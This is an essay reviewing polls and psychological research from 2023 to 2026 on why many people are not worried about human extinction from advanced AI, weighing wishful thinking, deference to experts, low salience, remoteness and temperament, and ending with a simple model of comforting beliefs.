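# Wishful thinking and deference to experts as reasons for not worrying about advanced AI

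## How worried the public is about advanced AI

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence (AI) systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, including systems more capable than today's. Leaders of the companies that build the most capable systems have warned that AI could slip out of human control. The gravest fear is extinction risk from AI, the chance that AI causes the death of all humans, though surveys of experts often widen the term to include a permanent loss of human control. Many people hear such warnings without worrying. Two common explanations are that they believe what they would like to be true about technology and that they leave the matter to specialists.

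Wishful thinking means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it, or less likely because one fears it. Someone who looks forward to what AI will do for medicine, or who can't bear the thought of machines out of control, may conclude that AI will turn out well. Deference means adopting a belief because an expert holds it instead of judging the evidence oneself. Hardly anyone checks an engineer's calculations before driving over a bridge, and people may trust AI experts in the same way. If wishful thinking explains why people don't worry, those with more to gain from AI, or more dread of it, should rate the danger lower than others who have seen the same evidence. If the reason is deference, public opinion should change when expert opinion does.

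Both explanations assume that people are not worried, which looks doubtful in 2026 because most Americans tell pollsters that AI concerns them. But expressed concern, the worry a person reports when a survey asks about AI, is different from salience, which is how much an issue occupies people unprompted and how high they rank it against other issues. People can express concern about an issue that has little salience for them. Most residents of an earthquake zone, for example, would agree that a big earthquake is coming but seldom think about it.

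Not worrying about advanced AI can mean at least three things. People may deny the danger because they think advanced AI will never arrive or will be harmless when it does. They may accept the danger but rarely think about it. Or they may accept it and think about it occasionally, but rank it below the cost of living and other immediate concerns.

People may deny that advanced AI is dangerous, accept the danger but rarely think about it, or rank it below other concerns, and these responses call for different explanations. Denial is a belief about how likely something is, so it can come from wishful thinking in the strict sense or from deference to an expert who sees nothing to fear. Rarely thinking about an accepted danger is a matter of attention. A wish might still play a part, since people avoid unpleasant thoughts, but it wouldn't lower their estimate of the danger. Confidence that specialists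 are handling the problem could likewise remove the worry without changing the belief. Ranking the danger low may need no special psychological explanation. A voter who thinks AI might kill everyone in forty years, and who can't see what she could do about it, may reasonably care more about this month's rent.

### The polls of 2026

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% of American adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25% were not so concerned (14%) or not concerned at all (11%). The poll of 1,202 adults ran from September 24 to 27 and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*.

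That 25% is the closest figure to a count of people who deny the danger, but it is probably too high, because someone who thinks the threat is real but remote could easily answer "not so concerned". The 11% who are not concerned at all are a better estimate of the firm deniers, though some of them may also accept the danger without feeling alarmed.

Timing may have pushed the 73% up, since the interviews followed well-publicised warnings about rogue AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). However, 53% in the same poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, nearly the same share as Quinnipiac had found in March, which is some evidence against a temporary spike. But views on AI's effect on daily life and its threat to human survival could have moved separately.

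ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), published on October 21, reports the results of a poll with the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos. When respondents rated possible consequences of the growth of AI, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The other 67% include everyone who gave that risk a lower rating, so some of them may still be worried about it. More respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), of many jobs disappearing (65%), of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%) and of greater economic inequality (54%). The 33% is close to the 38% who told Quinnipiac's interviewers that they were very concerned. A third of Americans or a little more therefore seem to be strongly concerned about survival, and the large majority in the Quinnipiac headline depends on adding those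 who were "somewhat concerned".

Other polls that autumn measured milder concerns. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked whether AI was developing too fast. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presented the findings on October 8. According to the Associated Press's report in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% said the pace was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Neither question measures fear of extinction, and a person could give the majority answer to both out of caution alone. In a survey from February, reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% had already said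 the pace was too fast.

People who are concerned about AI also aren't always concerned about what advanced AI might do by itself. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing it. The 73% may therefore include people who are very concerned about human survival because they picture a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, but who are quite relaxed about machines escaping control.

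In some polls, Republicans are less worried about AI than Democrats. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from September 18 to 21, reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. But CBS News found that views did not closely follow age or party, so the size of the gap must depend partly on the question. Where the gap appears, it may reflect something other than wishful thinking or deference to experts. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and some Republicans may be taking their view from him, though he is not an expert, or may share his distrust of regulation. The polls can't separate these possibilities.

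A Russian survey from November 3 to 6, 2026 allows a partial comparison with the American polls. The polling group Russian Field and the science site Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 18% called them definitely justified and 41% rather justified, while 31% called them exaggerated and 10% could not say. The age pattern was the reverse of the American one. Among Russians, 68% of those over 60 thought the fears justified, against 49% of those under 30, whereas in the AP-NORC poll Americans under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. Any explanation that assumes young people are naturally at ease with technology, or naturally alarmed by it, must account for both results. The Russian question also doesn't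 directly measure worry, because a person can consider a fear justified without having it.

### How much the answers depend on the question

These percentages are less firm than they look, because AI is a new subject for most people and their answers change with the wording of the question. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, examined this in April 2023 by asking 2,444 US adults online reworded questions from earlier polls, then adjusting the answers to match the adult population. Its researchers thought more work was needed to be sure that such questions measure real attitudes rather than pseudo-opinions, which people produce only because someone has asked.

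The poll provides evidence about one form of denial, the belief that advanced AI will never arrive. Rethink Priorities estimated that 67% of US adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people, and only 15% thought it not at all likely. At most a small minority of Americans, then, were calm in 2023 because they thought such AI would never arrive.

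Answers about extinction vary widely from one question to the next. The table adds a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken from May 29 to June 3, 2026, which Jain discussed in the magazine The Argument (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). It also includes an earlier YouGov poll that Rethink Priorities used for comparison.

| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
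| YouGov, 2023, as cited by Rethink Priorities | Extinction from AI is very or somewhat likely, with no time limit | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | It is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | It is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
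| ABC News, October 2026 | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

Different pairs of rows in this table suggest opposite trends, but neither comparison is sound, because the time limit and the threshold changed along with the year. Public worry appears to fall from 44% in 2023 to 27% in 2026 in one pair, and to rise from 22% to 33% in another.

The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. The earlier YouGov poll found that 18% of Americans were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people could take such a question to be about how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. If the question is about how bad it would be, nearly everyone ought to be very concerned, since human extinction would be about as bad as things get. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten"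 is even easier to agree with, because a respondent who puts the chance at one in a hundred can truthfully say yes.

Poll results can depend even on how AI is described. In early 2023, a Monmouth University poll found that just 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. A couple of months later, Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48%. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made people think of hostile robots, and Rethink Priorities offered more answers between good and harm. Rethink Priorities did not claim to know which difference mattered.

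Politeness or embarrassment could also distort answers in either direction, since respondents may fear looking unhinged or naive. Rethink Priorities tested for this by asking people to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while 9% of respondents held that view themselves. People may be slightly understating their own fears, or they may be poor at guessing what others think.

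Support for restraint depends less on how the question is worded. When Rethink Priorities asked about pausing some kinds of AI research, and mentioned that some technology leaders opposed a pause, a majority of 51% was still in favour, with 25% against. YouGov's versions of the question had found 58% to 61% in favour. Americans appear surer that they want AI developed cautiously than about what would happen if it weren't.

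### How often people think of AI, and where they rank it

Rethink Priorities also asked US adults how much they worried, in their daily lives, about the negative effects of AI on their own lives and on society. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, while 28% worried a fair amount or more, including fewer than 10% who worried a lot. In the YouGov poll of the same period, 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Fewer people therefore reported worrying day to day about AI's negative effects in general than reported concern about human extinction alone.

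This is good evidence that expressed concern and daily worry differ, but it does not prove that people were unusually calm about AI, because Rethink Priorities had no comparable figure for other issues. Perhaps 72% of Americans also worry little or not at all about nuclear war day to day.

The estimate dates from 2023, and later surveys have asked related questions in different words, so it is uncertain how much has changed since. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, which comes close to measuring worry itself, reports that the share of people who feel worried by AI has fallen over three years, to around four in ten. Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, found that attitudes to AI worsened in 2026, most of all among young adults, after two years of improvement. These surveys don't show whether a majority still goes through an ordinary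 day without worrying about AI.

The daily worry that does exist seems to have little to do with extinction. In Rethink Priorities' analysis, people who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry, and that expectation was more strongly linked to worry than a belief in extinction was. The organisation suggested that losing a job is easier to picture than the end of humanity, and that people may feel they can do something about job loss. It also said the link might be stronger because a question about overall good and harm covers all kinds of concerns about AI.

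People also see AI as riskier for society than for themselves. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40.3% of Americans saw generative AI, which produces text and images, as very or extremely risky for society, but only 32% saw it as that risky for the average American and 23% for themselves. Similarly, in the ABC poll, 42% call AI good for society and 50% call it good for them personally. People can easily acknowledge a danger in a survey and then forget about it if they think it mostly affects others.

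The clearest evidence of how voters rank AI against other issues comes from the poll that Jain discussed. In it, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high. By subtraction, only about 2% did both. They make up roughly a third of the voters who ranked AI in their top two, hardly more than the 27% among voters in general. Rounding makes this estimate very imprecise, but on these figures, believing that AI will probably end humanity does little to make voters rank it higher, and most of those who do rank it near the top are thinking of something other than extinction.

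The phrase "don't care" in the article's headline overstates the results of The Argument's poll. Voters could choose only two issues, and someone who ranks AI fifth still cares about it. AI ranks much higher in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, where respondents can report as many fears as they have. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the survey, describes interviews with 1,221 adults in April 2026. Harm from AI to the political process came third, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid of it, behind corrupt officials (61.1%) and American involvement in a new world war (58%). Harm from AI to the economy came seventh, at 49.7%. The two AI fears in the top ten concern politics and the economy, which fits the idea that extinction does not drive the ranking.

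Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. He and his colleagues noted that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already arrived. Jain compared this to abortion. Ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States, was unpopular in advance, but the polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. If he is right, the low ranking of AI among voters' concerns is a poor guide to how they will react later. People may also rank AI low because they feel powerless, which is neither wishful thinking nor deference to experts. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, expects self-driving trucks to threaten his job and brought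 up the killer robots of *Terminator*, but added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

Two things therefore need explaining. The first is why some people are unworried. In Quinnipiac's polling they are about a quarter of American adults, and fewer than half of that group are not concerned at all. Wishful thinking and deference apply most naturally to this group, because its members appear to think the danger is small. The second is a possible gap between concern and salience among the majority, who accept that there is a danger but may seldom think about it or may rank it low. The main evidence for this gap dates from April 2023 and early summer 2026, before the warnings of the following autumn, and the gap may have narrowed since. Wishful thinking or deference could explain it only if they reduced people's worry without changing their belief that the danger exists.

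## The reasons people give for not worrying

In the summer of 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people why they don't worry about extinction from AI. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, had just published a one-sentence statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Moss and Sleegers (2023) looked at people's reasons for disagreeing.

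The researchers recruited 1,101 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone read the statement, said whether they agreed with it and briefly explained why. The researchers then sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed, about 31% of the sample, into themes. One explanation could fall under several themes.

| Theme | What people wrote | Share of those who disagreed |
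|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | Other problems matter more | 36% |
| Not extinction | AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| Not yet | AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Control | AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| Benefits | AI does, or will do, a lot of good | 8.8% |
| Not capable | AI is not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough to do harm | 5.0% |
| Science fiction | The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
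| Not physical | AI has no body to do harm with | 0.6% |

The most common reason for disagreeing was that other priorities come first, which does not deny the danger. Respondents who gave this reason often named climate change. Those younger than the median were much more likely to give it (43.3%) than older ones (27.8%). Moss and Sleegers had not predicted this age gap, so it needs to be confirmed in a larger sample.

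The "not extinction" answers mostly restate the belief that needs explaining, though some of these respondents expected other kinds of harm from AI. The "not yet" answers are more informative, because many people seemed to think that if AI can't cause extinction today, nobody needs to worry about it yet. They may have assumed that AI won't become dangerous soon, or that there will be time to react when it does, but they rarely said so.

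Trust in experts is not among the themes. Only "control" and "benefits" come close to optimism about technology, and each covers about 30 people. But many respondents in the "control" group were making a claim about how computers work, namely that an AI can't do anything it isn't programmed to do. Fewer thought that people could and would regulate AI, which is at least a form of trust in institutions. The "benefits" answers varied. One respondent compared AI to nuclear weapons and wanted it controlled, but expected it to improve daily life. Another disliked "the fearful/pessimistic approach" and thought people should embrace the technology.

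At face value, optimism about technology explains less than a fifth of the disagreement, and deference to experts explains almost none.

### Why these answers don't rule out wishful thinking or deference

People can't always tell what caused their beliefs. Moss and Sleegers themselves pointed out that the explanation someone gives may be a rationalisation, and that he might go on disagreeing even if you talked him out of it.

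Wishful thinking is especially hard to detect by asking people why they aren't worried. Someone who dreads losing control of AI may, for that reason, find it convincing that computers only do what they are told. If a researcher asks why he isn't worried, he will talk about programming, and the researcher will classify his answer under "control". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is unusual in having reported such a motive. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a guide by a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, quotes an interview in which he asked himself why he had taken so long to see the danger. He said it is hard to accept that your life's work might threaten humanity, and "I didn't want to think too much about it". But he said this after he had changed his mind, and a survey taken five years earlier would probably have recorded a technical argument.

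Deference can go unreported too. A woman who once heard a professor say on the radio that dangerous AI was decades away may remember the claim but forget the professor. Her reason for not worrying would then be counted as "not yet" rather than deference. One belief that warnings about AI challenge, according to PauseAI, is that clever people are in charge and will sort everything out, but PauseAI gives no data on how many people hold it.

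The study's design also made deference harder to find. Moss and Sleegers analysed only the people who disagreed with the CAIS statement, leaving out those who were neutral or didn't know. Some of those left out wrote things like "I'm not knowledgeable on the topic", as you would expect from someone who leaves AI to specialists. Prominent AI scientists had also signed the statement, so anyone who knew that and deferred to them should have agreed with it.

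The wording of the statement must have inflated the figure for "other priorities". It called for treating the danger from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so people asked themselves whether AI belonged on that list, and many mentioned the other two dangers by name. A plainer question, such as "Why aren't you worried about AI?", might have drawn fewer comparisons and more answers about AI itself. The people who disagreed were also young, with a median age of 30, and the researchers did not adjust the figures to match the American population.

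Optimism may matter more than people's stated reasons suggest. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI across countries, found that a general belief in the benefits of science and technology was the strongest predictor of how people judged AI. This is a correlation, and it concerns attitudes to AI in general, not views on extinction. Still, a belief could well shape someone's view of AI without appearing in a short survey answer.

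The answers still have some value. Deference should be easier to notice in oneself than wishful thinking. Many people, if asked why they trust a bridge, will say without embarrassment that engineers designed it. If a large share of the people who rejected the statement had consciously left the question to AI experts, a few dozen of them would probably have said so. The study is therefore weak evidence against conscious deference being common in this group, and hardly any evidence about wishful thinking.

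### Low salience

There are explanations other than wishful thinking and deference to experts. The simplest is that most people would worry about extinction if they thought about it, but they rarely think about it because nothing in their lives brings it to mind.

If people don't worry because they rarely think about the danger, a burst of news about it should make them worry more, even if they learn nothing new about what experts believe. The news should also affect people with high hopes for AI as much as everyone else. If wishful thinking is the reason, hopeful people should discount the news. If deference is the reason, people's level of worry should change only when they learn something about expert opinion.

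Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, studied the lack of political attention to AI. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and it covers jobs and automation, not extinction, so applying its findings to extinction is an extrapolation. They found that AI was largely absent from party platforms and parties' social media, although voters were worried about it. Of the respondents, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. When people described the future of work in their own words, 37% of the answers were pessimistic and 11% were optimistic. Among people who had not read any political message about AI, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they would sign a petition on the subject.

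People can be pessimistic about an issue without giving it much attention. This counts against wishful thinking as a general explanation for political calm about AI, at least on jobs, because most of these people weren't hopeful.

But the experiment within the survey fits poorly with the idea that people only need reminding. Battiston and colleagues showed some respondents a statement by a fictitious politician that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points, but it had no clear effect on whether people would sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign by 3 and 3.5 points. In a follow-up with 2,991 respondents two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. However, reading three paragraphs by an invented politician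 is a weak reminder compared with losing a job or seeing the subject on the news every night.

Only about 3% of the sample signed a real petition. This doesn't prove that their concern was empty, because the polling company made the researchers put the link at the end of the questionnaire, when many people just want to finish.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report a similar combination of low salience and low optimism. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity. Optimism was concentrated among men and wealthier people. Wishful thinking could explain this pattern if those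 groups have more to gain from AI. But wealthier people also trust institutions more, as Trippenbach and colleagues point out, so trust could explain it just as well.

Events in September 2026 came close to a natural test of low salience, but they can't separate it from deference. A researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his post drew over 110 million views and an online panic followed. People suddenly started thinking about extinction just as they learned that AI researchers themselves put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more, and those estimates were part of what alarmed them.

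### Death, exponential growth and remoteness

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public. People avoid thinking about death, have a poor grasp of exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The evidence for all three comes mainly from research on other subjects.

The argument about death rests on terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded that they will die defend themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. Studies of cancer care and advertising suggest that people avoid or reject messages that remind them of death. The theory implies that a slogan about AI such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention and then put them off.

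Avoiding the thought of death overlaps with wishful thinking as an explanation. If a reminder of death leads someone to conclude that the danger is small, that is wishful thinking. Avoidance is a separate explanation only when the person changes the subject without changing their estimate of the danger. If avoidance is the reason, people will turn away from any message about death, whatever they hope for from AI, and will be more willing to discuss the same technology when nobody mentions dying.

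Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated multiplication. A quantity that doubles every year is 1,024 times as large after ten years. Someone who sees it grow from one unit to two in the first year, and assumes it will keep adding one unit a year, will expect it to be only 11 times as large. Trippenbach and colleagues think the same mistake makes people underestimate how fast AI could advance, especially if AI systems start to build better AI systems. The bias affects even highly educated people who know about it.

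If people are calm because they underestimate exponential growth, they should underestimate the benefits of AI as much as the dangers, since a person who can't picture how capable AI will be in ten years can't picture the medical discoveries either. A wishful thinker would play down only the dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues don't report testing this with forecasts about AI. The many "not yet" answers in the Rethink Priorities study fit the bias, but they also fit a sober view that AI is some way from being able to kill everyone. The explanation also assumes that AI will keep improving exponentially, and someone who understands exponential growth may be calm because they doubt that.

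A danger is remote when people can't connect it to anything they have experienced. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and most people know the idea only from films. If remoteness keeps people calm, they would worry more as AI affects their own lives, and they would worry first about harms they have experienced or can easily imagine. What they want to be true and what experts believe would make little difference.

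The main evidence specific to AI is a message test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran on October 20 and 21, 2025, with 1,063 Americans. The team wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (here, the risk of human extinction). In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them give every message the highest score.

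Of the six themes, messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Remoteness explains these results better than the avoidance of death does. Weapons of mass destruction kill people on an enormous scale, yet messages about them did better than messages about extinction. The theme of children also involves death, since people in focus groups kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers who killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots. If reminders of death put people off, both themes should have done worse. Extinction differs from them because people have no example of it to think of. Similarly, Trippenbach and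 colleagues argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War.

The test is limited evidence about whether people worry. Respondents chose which messages would move them to act, for instance by signing a petition, and a person can be frightened of extinction without seeing what a petition would do about it. Some theme also had to come last in a forced ranking, so the result doesn't show that the extinction messages failed to move people. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could lower its score a lot. An odd line about an AI therapist did this to the mental health theme, and different extinction messages might have scored better too. The test was designed to inform a campaign strategy and didn't measure respondents' fear of death or their grasp of exponential growth,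 so the reasons they found some themes more compelling than others have to be inferred.

A smaller survey also found that people worry more about familiar harms, but it suggests the difference is less dramatic. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes how 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI in October 2025. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, followed by job losses. Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in essentially every field, was not in the top four, but its average rating was still above "somewhat concerned", as was that of every other item except the suffering of AI systems. As in other polls, people worried more about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, with 43% more concerned about society and only 2.4% more concerned about themselves. How much people said they knew about AI made no detectable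 difference to their concern, which is weak evidence against the idea that the unworried are simply uninformed.

### Temperament and familiarity with technology

Some people may be calm about AI because they are calm about most things. *P(doom) versus AI optimism* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) provides evidence on this from a survey of 402 Americans in June 2023. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Half of the participants spent at least ten minutes with a chatbot (ChatGPT, Replika or Anima) before answering the questions, and the other half went straight to the questions. Everyone also filled in standard questionnaires on personality, self-esteem, social life, loneliness and how much they like using technology.

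Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and on the whole they viewed AI somewhat favourably. Those with more favourable views tended to be more agreeable, sociable and socially competent, to have higher self-esteem and to be more comfortable with technology. Lonelier people and those high in neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low moods) viewed AI more negatively.

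Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, reported the findings for the psychology news site PsyPost. The headline seems to conflict with national polls, including 2026 polls in which most Americans expressed concern about human survival. Part of the difference is due to timing, since the data were almost three years old when the article came out. But timing can't explain all of it, because a Monmouth University poll in early 2023 had already found 55% of Americans very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

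The wording probably matters more. Many people with moderate fears would tell Monmouth they are somewhat worried about an eventual threat, but would not tell Guingrich and Graziano they worry about AI taking over the world. Their participants were also aged 18 to 65 and had signed up to do paid tasks on the website Prolific. Such people are likely to be more comfortable with technology than the average American, a trait that went with a favourable view. Ten minutes with a friendly chatbot may also have softened a few answers.

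Larger surveys have found less optimism. The technology site Futurism reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of over 4,400 adults in which 47% called AI bad for humanity. *What does the public think about AI*, a review by the AI policy research centre GovAI, concluded that people in the United States and the United Kingdom may be more concerned than optimistic, but that results vary between surveys and many people have mixed feelings. Guingrich and Graziano's study is therefore more useful for the links it found between traits and attitudes than for its average level of optimism, since a sample that is too optimistic on average can still show which traits go with greater optimism.

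If temperament explains why some people don't worry about AI, they should also be unworried about burglary, illness and plane crashes. Wishful thinking and deference don't imply this. Someone with a large stake in AI could be cheerful about AI and anxious about everything else, and someone who defers to experts could worry about one danger and not another, depending on what the relevant experts believe about each. Guingrich and Graziano's results on neuroticism favour temperament, but they did not ask about other dangers. Travis M. found that people who worried about one of his 16 concerns tended to worry about the rest, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. That factor could be temperament, but it could equally be a dislike of AI, since all 16 items were about AI.

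The link with technology is harder to interpret. People who enjoy technology have a reason to want AI to turn out well, so their favourable views could be wishful. But they also have more experience of technology, and may have learned that most gadgets are harmless. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2026) found something similar among 472 people in Serbia. Those who knew more about AI were readier to see ChatGPT as a helpful tool, while those with negative attitudes to AI were more likely to see it as a threat to humanity's existence. Neither survey can show whether people liked the technology before they judged AI to be safe. To find out, researchers have to change what people want and see whether their beliefs change too.

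## How a wish can change a belief

Since the 1950s, psychologists have run experiments that change what people want and then measure what they expect. They have mostly used playing cards, small sums of money and, more recently, electric shocks. People's wishes clearly affected their answers in some of these experiments and made no difference in others.

### Wishful thinking, optimism bias and motivated reasoning

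Optimism bias means expecting better outcomes than the evidence warrants, and a wish is only one possible cause. In their 2007 review, *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Krizan and Windschitl mention people who underestimate their risk of a disease because nobody has properly told them what makes a person vulnerable to it. Someone who thinks computers can only follow instructions might underestimate the danger from AI in the same way, without caring much how AI turns out.

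It is hard to show that anyone has an optimism bias about AI. Doctors can compare a smoker's estimate of his lung cancer risk with the rate among smokers, but there is no such rate for AI takeovers because none has happened. Researchers can still test for wishful thinking without knowing the true risk. If two groups have the same evidence and differ only in what they want, any difference in what they expect must come from the wish.

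Motivated reasoning means searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, and it can affect judgments of any kind. People who do badly on a test, for instance, tend to think the test is less valid. Krizan and Windschitl treat wishful thinking as the part of motivated reasoning that concerns the future. They suggest that forecasts may be harder to distort than other judgments, because events can prove them wrong. If a football fan predicts a win on Saturday and his team loses, he may look foolish as well as be disappointed.

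This check mostly doesn't apply to forecasts about extinction. No fixed date will settle whether AI is safe, and if it does kill everyone, nobody will be left to point out that the optimists were wrong. Beliefs about AI may therefore be as easy to distort as people's opinions of a test they have failed. Krizan and Windschitl find the general evidence for motivated reasoning convincing.

People who want something to happen usually also expect it to happen. *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009) cites an early study in which 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win the 1932 American presidential election, while 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. This looks like wishful thinking, but the paper points out other possible explanations. Some voters may have switched to the candidate they expected to win. Others may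 have heard something about a candidate, such as that he was thoughtful, that made them both like him and expect him to do well.

The same doubts apply to the link that Guingrich and Graziano found between comfort with technology and favourable views of AI. Adjusting for how much people know wouldn't remove these doubts, because what they know also matters. For example, a nurse who has spent two years using an AI system that reads scans reliably may be both keen on AI and unafraid of it as a result. Only experiments that assign wishes at random avoid this problem.

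### A model of comforting beliefs

Economists have argued that a person may gain on balance from a slightly too optimistic belief, even though false beliefs lead to bad decisions. People live with their expectations long before they find out whether they were right, and in the meantime a comforting belief lowers their dread. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) builds on two models of this trade-off, by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2002) and by Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker (2005).

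A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the evidence supports a probability *p* that a disaster will happen, but a woman believes that the probability is *q*. *L* is how bad the disaster would be, and *a* is how much the prospect of it spoils her life now, so her dread is *aLq*. Being wrong costs her *c*(*q* − *p*)², which means that small errors cost little and large ones a lot. She ends up with the *q* that makes the following as large as possible:

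−*aLq* − *c*(*q* − *p*)²

If she lowers *q* a little, she saves dread at the rate *aL* and pays for the extra error at the rate 2*c*(*p* − *q*). She does best where the two rates are equal, which gives

*q* = *p* − *aL*/(2*c*)

with a floor at zero, because a probability can't be negative.

Let *p* be 0.20 and *aL* be 0.10. If *c* is 1, she believes that the probability is 0.15. Her dread is then 0.015 and the penalty for her error is 0.0025, a total of 0.0175. If she had believed the evidence, the total would have been 0.02, all of it dread. Believing 0.10 would also give a total of 0.02, because her dread and the penalty would each be 0.01. If mistakes matter less to her and *c* is only 0.4, she believes that the probability is 0.075. If *c* is 0.25 or below, she believes there is no danger.

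Engelmann and colleagues use a model of the same form. Their equivalent of *c* combines the money a person forfeits by being wrong with the mental effort of believing something against the evidence, which they assume is greater when the evidence is clear.

For most people, *c* may be very small where AI is concerned. A homeowner who talks herself out of worrying about fire may cancel her insurance, and she will regret it if the house burns down. A bus driver who talks himself out of worrying about AI loses almost nothing, because his beliefs have no effect on what AI companies build. His vote might matter, but it is very unlikely to prevent a disaster. If AI does kill everyone, it will kill him whether or not he expected it. Society might suffer badly if millions of people thought like him, but his own belief comforts him and does him hardly any harm.

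When *c* is tiny and the disaster is as bad as extinction, the formula gives a *q* of zero for almost anyone who feels any dread. The model then predicts that people believe whatever is most comfortable, so hardly anyone should call extinction likely, but 27% of voters in The Argument's poll did.

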